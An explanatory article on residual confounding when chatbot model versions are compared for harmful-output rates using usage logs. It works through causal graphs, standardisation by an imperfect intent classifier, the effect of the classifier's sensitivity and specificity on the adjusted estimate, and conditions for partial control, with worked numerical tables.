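# Residual confounding when a harm classifier stands in for user intent in comparisons of deployed model versions

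## Comparing two model versions from usage logs

Residual confounding is the bias that remains in a comparison after an analyst adjusts for an imperfect measure of whatever made the compared groups different. Epidemiologists have worked on it for more than four decades, mostly in studies of drugs and diseases. It also arises when a company compares two versions of its chatbot's language model from usage logs. The logs show how often each version produced a harmful reply but not what the users were trying to do, and one version may have served more people who wanted something harmful. An analyst can run a classifier over the users' messages and adjust for its score, but some of the bias remains because the classifier makes mistakes.

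*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports OpenAI's figures for several kinds of harmful output from its GPT-5 series, measured per 100,000 assistant turns (individual replies). From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate of hateful output rose from 17.8 to 39.0, while the rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9. The GPT-5.2 figures come from roughly 200,000 conversations and the GPT-5.4 figures from roughly 700,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the doubling in hateful output. But the GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 2025 and January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The two rates cannot show whether the model caused the rise or a different mix of people and requests did.

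In the same data, Williams and colleagues found that the typical category's weekly rate varied more within the life of a single version than between successive versions, which is a reason for caution. The categories that moved most varied more between versions. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, or from changes in who was using the product and for what.

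Developers do act on such signals. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew an update to o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. A mistaken rollback wastes some work, but it is easier to notice than the opposite mistake of keeping a worse model because its first users happened to make milder requests.

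### How versions come to have different users

The logs of two model versions mostly cover different periods. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) notes that a new model typically launches alongside marketing campaigns, press coverage and seasonal swings in demand. When everyone receives the new version at once, no group remains on the old one for comparison. Companies could keep some users on the old version, but many dislike the cost of maintaining it and the inconsistency for customers. The paper is about user engagement, but comparisons of harm face the same difficulty.

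Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, encountered residual confounding in data from Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They classified more than 500,000 interactions on which users had left feedback, looking for conversations that risked giving users distorted beliefs, or leading them to judgments and actions at odds with their own values. The rate of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Riskier topics had become more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the topic mix could not explain the whole increase. Users also showed signs of vulnerability more often, and the data could not show why. People might have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or a more vulnerable group might have begun leaving feedback. The rise was also gradual, whereas an effect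 of the model alone should have appeared as a step at the release date. Sharma and colleagues declined to attribute the increase to any model version. That seems right, because topic is only a rough proxy for what users bring to a conversation, and any increase that remains after adjusting for it could come from the model or from the users.

Users also choose which model version to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise summaries, picks a model known for them, and then rates its summaries highly. After the launch of GPT-5, paying subscribers could return to the older GPT-4o, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports, so the old version's users included people who had sought it out. Restricting the comparison to people who used both versions doesn't fully solve the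 problem, because the same people may write different requests to each version. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines users of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations in which GPT-4 became available about six months after GPT-3.5. It finds that the phrasing of 246 users who switched had settled by their last GPT-3.5 sessions and then shifted again with GPT-4, about as much as a newcomer's does.

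Subscription plans sort users by spending and by how heavily they use the product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 list GPT-6 Sol for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna for the Free and Go plans. Staged releases temporarily sort users in the same way. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol went first to Pro users, with other paid plans to follow. OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra off by default at launch in eligible business and university workspaces, so administrators decided who had it. Usage limits can also move people between models during the day. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which would have given the smaller model a disproportionate share of heavy users' requests.

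Automatic routing assigns a model based on what the user has written. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router that had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. If the routing classifier resembles the one an analyst later uses to adjust for user intent, the two will tend to make the same errors.

None of these mechanisms has to involve bad intentions. A price difference distorts a comparison of harm only if people on the more expensive plan want different things. The direction of the distortion is hard to guess, because someone running a large misuse operation might pay for the best model available, while someone idly testing the limits might stay on the free one.

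### The causal graph

We can state the problem with four variables. A is the model version, with A = 1 for the new version and A = 0 for the old. U is the user's intent, which the logs do not record. In the simplest case, U = 1 means ill intent and U = 0 means anything else. Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 when the reply is harmful under a stated policy. An automated classifier, the outcome grader, usually assigns this label. W is the intent flag, the yes-or-no output of a separate classifier that reads the user's text. The flag comes from applying a threshold to that classifier's continuous intent score. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each conversation has one request and one reply.

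In the standard graph, U has arrows to A, Y and W, and A has an arrow to Y. The arrow from A to Y is the effect that the developer wants to know. The arrows from U to A and Y make intent a confounder, meaning a common cause of the version someone uses and the reply they get. These arrows create a "backdoor path" from A back to U and on to Y, which can make version and harm associated even if the versions behave identically. The arrow from U to W represents the assumption that the flag registers intent. No arrow joins W to A or Y.

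Jin and Syrgkanis use a more detailed graph, with separate nodes for the context a model receives and the text it generates. In their graph, once the context and the choice of model are fixed, the user's hidden state has no further influence on the generated text. This is reasonable for a chatbot, which receives the words of a request but not the motive behind it. The arrow from U to Y therefore stands for a chain in which ill-intended people tend to write different requests, and those requests draw harmful replies more often.

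Using text in place of an unrecorded confounder is an established practice in social science. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, review more than a dozen applications that use text to adjust for confounding. They illustrate the method with the effect of smoking on life expectancy, inferring a person's occupation from social media posts. Under the backdoor criterion, which they set out, the variables an analyst adjusts for must block every backdoor path, and none may be a consequence of the treatment. For chat logs, this means that an intent flag should use only what the user wrote before the reply under study, because a flag computed from follow-up messages would partly reflect how the model had answered. Keith and colleagues list the effect of classifier error on the final estimate among the field's open problems.

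### Crude and true effects

Statisticians define a model's causal effect using potential outcomes. For each conversation, let Y₁ be the outcome if the new version answered and Y₀ the outcome if the old version answered. Only one of the two happens. The averages over all conversations, E[Y₁] and E[Y₀], are the harmful-output rates the developer would see if it gave everyone the new version or everyone the old one. The true risk difference is E[Y₁] − E[Y₀], and the true risk ratio is E[Y₁] / E[Y₀].

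A numerical example shows how much these can differ from the rates in a log. Suppose each version has handled a million conversations, and users had ill intent in 1% of the old version's conversations and 2% of the new version's.

| | Old version (A = 0) | New version (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with ill intent | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful replies to ill intent | 200 (2,000 per 100,000) | 300 (1,500 per 100,000) |
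| Other conversations | 990,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmful replies to others | 99 (10 per 100,000) | 98 (10 per 100,000) |
| All harmful replies | 299 (29.9 per 100,000) | 398 (39.8 per 100,000) |

The new version is safer with ill-intended users and no different with the rest. The crude estimate, which ignores intent, nevertheless makes it look worse:

Crude risk difference = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 39.8 − 29.9 = +9.9 per 100,000

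The crude risk ratio is 1.33. If intent were on record, the analyst could remove the distortion by standardisation, which means taking each version's harm rate at each level of intent and averaging those rates with the same weights for both versions. With weights from all two million conversations, of which 1.5% have ill intent, the rate for version a is

E[Yₐ] = P(Y = 1 | A = a, U = 1) × P(U = 1) + P(Y = 1 | A = a, U = 0) × P(U = 0)

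This comes to 32.35 per 100,000 for the new version and 39.85 for the old. The true risk difference is −7.5 per 100,000 and the risk ratio is 0.81, so the crude comparison has the wrong sign.

Standardisation by intent recovers the true effect only under three conditions, stated formally in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024). First, the observed outcome must equal the potential outcome for the version actually used. This requires "the new version" to refer to a single configuration, an assumption weakened if the system prompt changes halfway through a deployment. Second, both versions must have served users at every level of intent. Third, among users with the same intent, which version someone got must be unrelated to how either version would have answered them. The third condition is the most demanding because it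 requires intent to be the only confounder. Analysts can relax it by comparing users who match on variables the logs record, such as subscription plan or country, so that it has to hold only within each matched group.

### Three questions that sound alike

"Is the new version more harmful?" can mean several things, and the example gives a different answer to each.

The −7.5 just computed is the effect over all users. It compares everyone having the new version with everyone having the old one, and it suits a decision about a default model. Jin and Syrgkanis define a model's marginal model value as the average result of giving that model to the whole target population, and treat it as the main target when comparing a fixed set of models.

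The effect among those who used the new version, E[Y₁ | A = 1] − E[Y₀ | A = 1], compares their outcomes with those they would have had with the old one. The weights now come from that group, where 2% have ill intent. Their actual rate was 39.8 per 100,000, and with the old version it would have been 49.8. The difference is −10.0, larger in magnitude than −7.5 because this group contains a larger share of the users for whom the versions differ. A developer deciding whether to take the new version away from its current users needs this number. Some theorems about imperfect confounders also require fewer assumptions for this effect than for the effect over everyone.

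The total change after launch is the harmful-output rate afterwards minus the rate before, with no adjustment for changes in who the users are. If all the old version's conversations came before the launch and all the new version's came after, the total change is +9.9 per 100,000. This combines −10.0 from the model's better behaviour with its current users and +19.9 from the shift to a more ill-intentioned group of users. A moderation team planning its workload should use the +9.9, since it has to handle harmful outputs whatever caused the change.

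Some of the +19.9 may be a consequence of the launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes as a major concern that deploying any model will change what users send, especially if they adapt to new abilities. A more capable model might attract people who had found the old one useless for their purposes. An estimate of the full consequences of release should include that attraction, so adjusting for intent would remove part of the effect. The before-and-after figure doesn't isolate those consequences either, because it also includes the effects of the season, press coverage and everything else that changed in the same weeks. Adjusting for intent is appropriate when estimating the effect over all users or the effect among the new version's users, because both hold the mix of intentions fixed.

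### The intent flag and its errors

Since U is missing from the logs, the analyst standardises by W instead. The adjusted estimate has the same form as the true one, with the flag in the place of intent. For each version the calculation is

P(Y = 1 | A = a, W = 1) × P(W = 1) + P(Y = 1 | A = a, W = 0) × P(W = 0)

and the adjusted risk difference is the result for A = 1 minus the result for A = 0. Residual confounding is the gap between the adjusted estimate and the true effect.

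The size of that gap depends partly on how often the flag is wrong. Sensitivity, P(W = 1 | U = 1), is the share of ill-intended requests that the classifier flags. Specificity, P(W = 0 | U = 0), is the share of other requests that it does not flag. If the classifier in the example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, it flags 8,000 of the old version's 10,000 conversations with ill intent and 9,900 of the 990,000 others.

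An analyst looking at a flagged conversation wants the reverse probability, the chance that the user really had ill intent. This is the positive predictive value. Within version a it follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(U = 1 | W = 1, A = a) = sensitivity × P(U = 1 | A = a) / [sensitivity × P(U = 1 | A = a) + (1 − specificity) × P(U = 0 | A = a)]

The share of flagged conversations that involve ill intent is 45% for the old version (8,000 of 17,900) and 62% for the new one (16,000 of 25,800). The classifier and its error rates are the same for both versions, and only the share of ill-intentioned users differs. The negative predictive value, which is the chance that an unflagged conversation is free of ill intent, differs only slightly, at 99.8% for the old version and 99.6% for the new one.

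Most of the epidemiological theory concerns errors of a particular kind. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, call misclassification nondifferential when the probability of each recorded value depends on the true confounder and on nothing else in the problem:

P(W = w | U, A, Y) = P(W = w | U)

Zhang and Lee write the condition as two statements, which is useful for chat logs because the evidence for each is so different.

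One statement is that, given intent, the flag W is independent of the version A. The flag must catch the same share of ill-intended requests, and raise false alarms at the same rate, for both versions. In the example, the 80% and 99% figures must hold for each version.

The other is independence from the output, meaning that W is independent of Y given the version and the intent. Of the 20,000 ill-intended requests that went to the new version, 300 drew a harmful reply. For the condition to hold, the classifier must flag 80% of those 300 and also 80% of the 19,700 that drew a harmless reply.

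The theorems of Ogburn and VanderWeele and of Zhang and Lee assume both statements. The usual argument for an intent classifier supports only independence from the version. The classifier works from the user's text without information about which model will answer, so there is no obvious reason for it to err more often on one version's traffic. This argument is sensible, at least where no similar classifier decided the routing. Independence from the output is doubtful because the model bases its reply on the same words that the classifier scored.

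## How an imperfect intent flag leaves confounding behind

Even if the classifier's errors depend only on the user's intent, adjusting for its flag removes just part of the confounding. Epidemiologists have known this since at least 1980, when Greenland's *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* illustrated how misclassifying a confounder weakens control over it. How much confounding remains depends on how often the classifier errs, how common ill intent is, and how unevenly users with ill intent are divided among the versions.

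This example changes only the harm rates from the previous one. It keeps the classifier and the two million conversations, with ill intent in 1% of the old version's and 2% of the new version's. The old version now gives a harmful reply to 10% of ill-intended requests and 0.1% of other requests. The new version halves both rates, to 5% and 0.05%. These rates are well above those in OpenAI's logs, but they keep the counts large enough to follow by hand.

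| | Old version (A = 0) | New version (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with ill intent | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful replies to ill intent | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Other conversations | 990,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmful replies to others | 990 (0.1%) | 490 (0.05%) |
| All harmful replies | 1,990 (199 per 100,000) | 1,490 (149 per 100,000) |

The true risk ratio is 0.50 among ill-intended users and 0.50 among everyone else, so it is 0.50 in any target population that mixes the two. The crude risk ratio is 149 / 199 = 0.75. The new version halved the risk for both groups, but the crude rate fell by only a quarter because ill-intended requests became twice as common at the same time.

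### Adjusting for the flag

The classifier flags 80% of ill-intended conversations and mistakenly flags 1% of the others. The next table gives the expected results. An analyst would see every row except the two that count ill-intended conversations.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 17,900 | 25,800 |
| With ill intent (hidden) | 8,000 (45%) | 16,000 (62%) |
| Harmful replies | 810 (4.52%) | 805 (3.12%) |
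| Unflagged conversations | 982,100 | 974,200 |
| With ill intent (hidden) | 2,000 (0.20%) | 4,000 (0.41%) |
| Harmful replies | 1,180 (0.120%) | 685 (0.070%) |

Across both versions the classifier flags 43,700 of the two million conversations, or 2.185%. Standardising each version to that share gives

Old version: 4.52% × 0.02185 + 0.120% × 0.97815 ≈ 216 per 100,000

New version: 3.12% × 0.02185 + 0.070% × 0.97815 ≈ 137 per 100,000

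The adjusted risk ratio is 0.63. If the analyst could have standardised by intent itself, the two rates would have been about 248 and 124, a ratio of 0.50. Analysing flagged and unflagged conversations separately doesn't remove the confounding either. The risk ratio is 0.69 among the flagged and 0.59 among the unflagged, so in both groups the new version looks worse than it is.

### Why equal error rates leave unequal groups

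Equal error rates do not make the two versions' flagged groups alike. Bayes' rule shows why most clearly in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a user has ill intent divided by the probability that the user does not. For a flagged conversation,

odds of ill intent after the flag = odds before the flag × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the multiplier is 80% / 1% = 80 for both versions. It raises the old version's odds from 1:99 to 80:99 (the 45% in the table) and the new version's from 2:98 to 160:98 (the 62%). The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the resulting odds differ because the starting odds differ.

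For an unflagged conversation, the multiplier on the odds of harmful intent is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 20% / 99%, or about 0.2. The missed cases make up only 0.20% and 0.41% of unflagged conversations, but they produce 200 of the 1,180 harmful replies in this group under the old version (17%) and 200 of 685 under the new one (29%).

Each multiplier is the same for both versions, so it cancels when we compare them. The new version's odds of ill intent were 2.02 times the old version's before the classifier ran, and they are still 2.02 times as high among both flagged and unflagged conversations. Sorting conversations by the flag therefore does not change the association between version and intent, as measured by the odds ratio.

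Adjustment still reduces the confounding, for two reasons. First, it gives both versions the same share of flagged conversations, where before they had 1.79% and 2.58%. Second, a fixed odds ratio corresponds to a smaller proportional gap when ill intent is common within a group, so the shares of ill intent among flagged conversations, 45% and 62%, differ by a factor of only 1.4 rather than 2. To measure the combined effect, we can standardise the hidden share of ill intent in the same way as the harm rates. Adjustment effectively changes the shares from 1% and 2% to 1.18% and 1.76%, whereas adjusting for intent itself would have set both to 1.5%. About two-thirds of the remaining gap comes from the flagged group, and the rest from missed cases among the unflagged.

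This gap passes directly into the harm rates. In their proofs, Ogburn and VanderWeele write the rate in each flagged or unflagged group as a weighted average of the two true rates, with the hidden shares of intent as weights. For flagged conversations this gives

Old version: 45% × 10% + 55% × 0.1% ≈ 4.5%

New version: 62% × 5% + 38% × 0.05% ≈ 3.1%

The new version's average puts more weight on its higher rate, so its advantage shrinks and the ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

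Adjusting for an imperfect measure of a confounder sometimes leaves no bias. *Quantitative bias analysis for a misclassified confounder* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2020) describes four such situations. In the three obvious ones, the measure has no errors, the confounder does not affect the outcome, or the confounder does not affect who receives which treatment. In the less obvious fourth, the faulty measure itself determines the treatment. For example, a doctor might decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant after checking the patient's recorded use of sedatives, unaware of what the patient buys without a prescription. Adjusting for the record is then enough, because the doctor's decision depended on the record and not on the true use. The same would hold for a chatbot service if a router chose the version from the intent flag alone, the analyst adjusted for that same flag, and nothing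 unrecorded influenced both the flag and the routing. When users choose a version themselves, or arrive because of press coverage, their actual intentions affect which version they get, and adjusting for the flag leaves some confounding.

### How much of the confounding remains

According to Ogburn and VanderWeele, Savitz and Baron (1989) provided a framework for quantifying the shortfall as the percentage of the crude estimate's bias that remains after adjustment. In symbols,

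share remaining = (adjusted − true) / (crude − true)

For the risk ratios in the example, the share of the bias that remains is (0.63 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50), or 53% using unrounded inputs. This share depends somewhat on the scale. Ratios combine by multiplication, so it is arguably better to take logarithms first, which gives 58%. The risk differences are −50 (crude), −79 (adjusted) and −124 (true) per 100,000, which gives 60%. On either of the last two scales, the flag has removed about 40% of the bias. The percentages below use logarithms.

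An analyst cannot compute this share from ordinary logs, because the formula contains the true effect. The formula is more useful for planning a study, when the analyst can assume plausible error rates and shares of ill intent and calculate how much confounding would remain. Savitz and Baron ran simulations like this and found that the remaining share falls as sensitivity and specificity rise. If the developer has measured the classifier's error rates well, the analyst can even work back from the flagged data to the 0.50.

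### Which errors do the most damage

The next table varies sensitivity and specificity one at a time, with everything else in the example fixed. The crude risk ratio is 0.75 and the true risk ratio is 0.50 throughout.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Adjusted risk ratio | Share of confounding remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.69 | 80% |
| **80%** | **99%** | **0.63** | **58%** |
| 90% | 99% | 0.61 | 50% |
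| 100% | 99% | 0.59 | 42% |
| 80% | 90% | 0.73 | 93% |
| 80% | 95% | 0.71 | 86% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.56 | 27% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.54 | 20% |

Specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Lowering specificity from 99% to 95% adds more residual confounding than lowering sensitivity by thirty points. A classifier that catches every ill-intended request but falsely flags 1% of the others leaves 42% of the confounding in place, compared with 20% for one that misses a fifth of ill-intended requests but has no false positives.

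Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because it applies to far more conversations. The old version has 990,000 conversations without ill intent, so each percentage point of specificity lost adds 9,900 false alarms, about as many as there are ill-intended conversations in total. A percentage point of sensitivity changes the flag on only 100 conversations. With a specificity of 90%, the old version would have 99,000 mistaken flags alongside 8,000 correct ones, and adjusting for the flag would be barely better than not adjusting.

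Suppose that raising the classifier's threshold cut sensitivity from 80% to 50% and increased specificity from 99% to 99.9%. The adjusted risk ratio would still be 0.63. A moderation team would probably object to missing half of all ill-intended requests, but the stricter threshold would be no worse for adjustment. Because the best threshold for moderation may not be the best for adjustment, an analyst who inherits a flag from the moderation team should check whether the underlying score is available.

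False positives can leave more confounding behind than false negatives even when the confounder is much more common. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* (Lee, Coombs and Afolalu, 2019) examined whether an unmeasured trait could explain why teenagers who vape are more likely to take up smoking. In its basic calculation, vaping has no effect on smoking, and 20% of teenagers have a trait that makes both habits more likely. Ignoring the trait produces a spurious odds ratio of 1.63. Adjusting for a measure of the trait that is wrong 10% of the time in both directions lowers the odds ratio to 1.28, which leaves 44% of the excess over 1. The odds ratio is 1.25 when the measure produces only false positives and 1.06 when it produces only false negatives. Philip Morris's research division contributed to the paper, which argues that a gateway effect remains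 unproven. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the calculation depends only on the stated assumptions.

At the opposite extreme, the flag carries no information about intent. Nab and colleagues show that, for a given sensitivity, the bias is largest in this case, when sensitivity equals one minus specificity. For example, if a classifier flags 80% of ill-intended requests and 80% of all others, adjusting for its flag leaves the crude estimate of 0.75 unchanged.

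The next table varies the last quantity, the share of users with ill intent, while keeping it twice as high under the new version. Sensitivity returns to 80% and specificity to 99%.

| Ill intent (old, new) | Crude risk ratio | Adjusted risk ratio | Share of confounding remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 92% |
| **1%, 2%** | **0.75** | **0.63** | **58%** |
| 5%, 10% | 0.92 | 0.61 | 33% |
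| 10%, 20% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 29% |

When ill intent is very rare, the flag is almost useless for adjustment. At rates of 0.1% under the old version and 0.2% under the new one, false alarms make up 93% of the old version's flagged conversations and 86% of the new version's. There is also less confounding to remove at these rates, because most harmful replies go to ordinary users, who are much the same under both versions. So although the flag removes a larger share of the confounding at 1% and 2% than at 0.1% and 0.2%, the adjusted estimate is further from the truth at 1% and 2% than at either end of the table.

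That reassurance about rare intent depends on the harm rates. For some harms, such as detailed help with a weapon, ordinary users may hardly ever receive a harmful reply by accident. Nearly all harmful replies would then go to a tiny ill-intended group, so doubling that group would nearly double the crude rate. Adjusting for a flag with 99% specificity would remove very little of the distortion. This is the least favourable case for adjustment, and it covers some of the harms developers worry about most.

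### When the crude comparison has the wrong sign

In the main example, all three estimates show that the new version is safer, and the developer is wrong only about how much safer. This is no longer true when the shift in users is larger. If ill intent rises to 4% of the new version's conversations and everything else stays the same, the new version gives 2,000 harmful replies in its 40,000 ill-intended conversations and 480 in the other 960,000. The total is 2,480, compared with 1,990 for the old version, so the crude risk ratio is 1.25.

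| | Ill intent 2% under the new version | Ill intent 4% under the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Crude risk ratio | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Adjusted, specificity 99% | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Adjusted, specificity 95% | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| True risk ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A developer relying on the crude figure might withdraw a model that halves harmful output for every kind of user. Adjusting for the flag gives 0.81, which correctly shows a reduction but puts it at 19% when it is really 50%. A developer that required a reduction of, say, 30% before paying for a full rollout would wrongly decide against it. The mechanism is the same as before, with ill intent now accounting for 77% of the new version's flagged conversations and still 45% of the old version's.

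The correct sign also depends on the classifier being as good as assumed. With a specificity of 95%, the adjusted risk ratio is 1.06, so the new version still looks slightly more dangerous. An analyst who reported that the increase "persists after controlling for intent" would mislead readers about the model, even though the phrase accurately describes the calculation.

In both versions of the example, the adjusted estimate lies between the crude estimate and the truth. A theorem guarantees this under conditions that the example meets. An analyst who could rely on the theorem would know from the crude estimate of 1.25 and the adjusted estimate of 0.81 that the true value was at most 0.81, but not how far below.

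Errors this large can also occur outside the example. *Mismeasurement and the resonance of strong confounders* examined cases in which both a confounder and a variable with no real effect are measured with error. Misclassifying 15% of observations could make the variable with no effect appear to alter risk by as much as 50%. Only strong confounding produces a bias this large, but intent is plausibly a strong confounder, since in the example it multiplies the rate of harmful replies by 100.

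### Why more data does not help

Classifier errors do not average out over more conversations, even in the enormous logs of companies that run chatbots. *Reflection on modern methods* (Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the opposite belief first among five myths about measurement error. A larger sample brings an estimate closer to the value it would have with unlimited data, but measurement error can make that value differ from the true one. In the main example, the adjusted risk ratio settles on 0.63, and the quantities that produce this figure (the error rates, the shares of ill intent and the harm rates) do not depend on the number of conversations.

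More data can make the result more misleading, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. If conversations are independent, 10,000 per version would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.2, which is too wide to be of much use but includes the true value of 0.50. A million per version would give an interval of about 0.59 to 0.68, which excludes the true value, and 100 million would give 0.629 to 0.637. Confidence intervals account only for chance variation, which is a minor source of error in very large logs.

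Nab and colleagues observed the same thing in simulations. They generated 5,000 datasets for each of several scenarios in which a treatment raised a continuous outcome by exactly 1, and then adjusted for a confounder measured with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In one scenario, weighting people by their probability of treatment gave an estimate that was too high by 0.29 on average, both with 100 people per dataset and with 1,000. But the proportion of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect fell from 84% with 100 people to 8% with 1,000. Regression, another standard method of adjustment, did no better, with a bias of 0.32 at both sample sizes.

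When a confounder is measured imperfectly, larger samples also make false positives more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Their analyst has no thermometer readings, only people's ratings of how hot it felt. In simulations of 120 days, adjusting for these ratings left a statistically significant link between ice cream and deaths 92% of the time. They then calculated false-positive rates for different sample sizes, using measures with a reliability (the share of their variation that reflects the real quantity) of 0.8, a level psychologists usually accept. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 9% of the time with 300 observations, 16% with 3,000 and 25% with 30,000. The rate rose even though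 they assumed weaker confounding in the larger studies.

Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that a moderately reliable measure of a confounder could produce more false positives than a very poor one, which suggests that improving an intent classifier could make a comparison less trustworthy. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this result to an assumption that the exposure and the confounder are equally unreliable, so that improving one measure also improves the other. When only the confounder is measured with error, the spurious association in their linear model falls steadily as the measure improves. Chat logs are closer to this case because the developer normally knows exactly which version produced each reply.

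Improving the classifier is therefore a better use of effort than collecting more conversations. In the main example, cutting false alarms from 1% of ordinary conversations to 0.1% lowers the adjusted risk ratio from 0.63 to 0.56.

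## When the adjusted estimate lies between the crude one and the truth

In every version of the running example, the adjusted risk ratio lies between the crude ratio and the true one. Epidemiologists call this partial control, and for three decades many treated it as a general fact about binary confounders. Ogburn and VanderWeele trace the claim to Greenland's 1980 paper, *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates*. Later methodological and applied work cited it without qualification, although nobody had proved it. In 1993 Brenner showed that the claim could fail for confounders with more than two levels, and advised relying on it only for binary ones. Ogburn and VanderWeele then found that it requires a further condition even for binary confounders.

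### The condition on intent

The condition, which they call monotonicity, is that the confounder moves the outcome in the same direction in both treatment groups. For chat logs, this means that ill intent must raise the harm rate under both versions,

P(Y = 1 | A = a, U = 1) ≥ P(Y = 1 | A = a, U = 0) for a = 0 and a = 1,

or lower it under both. The sizes of the two effects can differ as much as they like. If the condition holds, the classifier's errors are nondifferential and intent is the only confounder, then the adjusted estimate lies between the crude estimate and the true effect, whether the analyst uses risk differences, risk ratios or odds ratios. The proof also works for a graded outcome, such as a score for how harmful each reply is.

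Ogburn and VanderWeele expect most epidemiological studies to meet the condition, but they give two medical cases that might not. One is the effect of type 2 diabetes on high blood pressure, confounded by use of the drug thiazide. Thiazide lowers blood pressure in most people, but it also raises blood sugar, so it might worsen diabetes enough to increase the risk of high blood pressure among diabetics. The other case involves two inherited blood disorders, sickle cell trait and a form of thalassemia. Each protects against malaria on its own, but there is evidence that people with both lose the protection.

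### Why the three estimates fall in order

Ogburn and VanderWeele's proof goes through four lemmas. A shorter route uses the hidden shares of ill intent from the running example. For either version, each of the three harm rates has the form

rate among other users + (rate among ill-intended users − rate among other users) × share with ill intent

and only the share changes. The crude rate uses the version's own share, and the true rate uses the overall share of 1.5%. The adjusted rate uses the share that results from standardising by the flag:

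P(U = 1 | A = a, W = 1) × P(W = 1) + P(U = 1 | A = a, W = 0) × P(W = 0)

The first task is to show that this share always lies between the other two.

Ill intent is more common in the new version's conversations than in conversations overall. Because the flag's errors don't depend on the version, ill intent is also more common among the new version's flagged conversations than among all flagged conversations, and the same is true of unflagged ones. Averaging the rates for all flagged and all unflagged conversations with the weights P(W = 1) and P(W = 0) gives the overall rate of 1.5%, so averaging the new version's higher rates with the same weights must give at least 1.5%.

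The adjusted share also can't exceed the new version's 2%. Both numbers are weighted averages of the same two figures, the 62% of flagged conversations and the 0.41% of unflagged conversations that involve ill intent. The 2% uses the new version's flagged share, 2.58%, as the weight on the first figure, while the adjusted share uses the overall flagged share, 2.185%. The adjusted share is lower because it puts less weight on the larger figure. (If a classifier flagged ill intent less often than other intent, the order of the two figures and the order of the two flagged shares would both reverse, so the conclusion would still hold.) For the old version, the adjustment puts more weight on the larger figure, so its adjusted share lies between 1% and 1.5%.

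| | Crude | Adjusted | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with ill intent, new version | 2% | 1.76% | 1.5% |
| Share with ill intent, old version | 1% | 1.18% | 1.5% |
| Harm rate per 100,000, new version | 149 | 137 | 124 |
| Harm rate per 100,000, old version | 199 | 216 | 248 |
| Risk ratio | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Adjustment moves each version's harm rate part of the way from its crude value to its true value, whatever effect ill intent has on harm. *On the bias of adjusting for a non-differentially mismeasured discrete confounder* (Peña, Balgi and colleagues, 2021) states this single-version result as a separate theorem. We use monotonicity only when we compare the versions. If ill intent raises harm under both, the new version's rate falls from crude to adjusted to true, while the old version's rate rises. Both changes lower the ratio of the new rate to the old, so the crude ratio is the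 highest, the true ratio is the lowest, and the adjusted ratio lies between them.

Ogburn and VanderWeele prove that, under monotonicity, raising a classifier's sensitivity or specificity reduces the bias when both are at least 50%.

### When ill intent works in opposite directions

Without monotonicity, the errors in the two harm rates can offset each other, and a partial correction can reduce that offset. Ogburn and VanderWeele show this with an invented study of 1,194 people. Under A = 1 the confounder raises the risk of the outcome from 2.3% to 11.5%, and under A = 0 it lowers the risk from 9.1% to 0.5%. The recorded confounder has 100% sensitivity and 75% specificity. Their printed table has 339 in one cell where the totals require 300.

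| | Crude | Adjusted | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under A = 1 | 7.96% | 7.00% | 6.48% |
| Risk under A = 0 | 6.40% | 5.82% | 5.20% |
| Risk ratio | 1.244 | 1.203 | 1.246 |

Both crude risks are about 23% too high, so the crude ratio is almost exactly right. Adjustment brings each risk closer to the truth, but it removes about two-thirds of the excess under A = 1 and only half under A = 0, so the ratio moves further from the truth. An analyst who trusted the partial control result would see the estimate fall from 1.244 to 1.203 and wrongly conclude that the true ratio was 1.203 or less.

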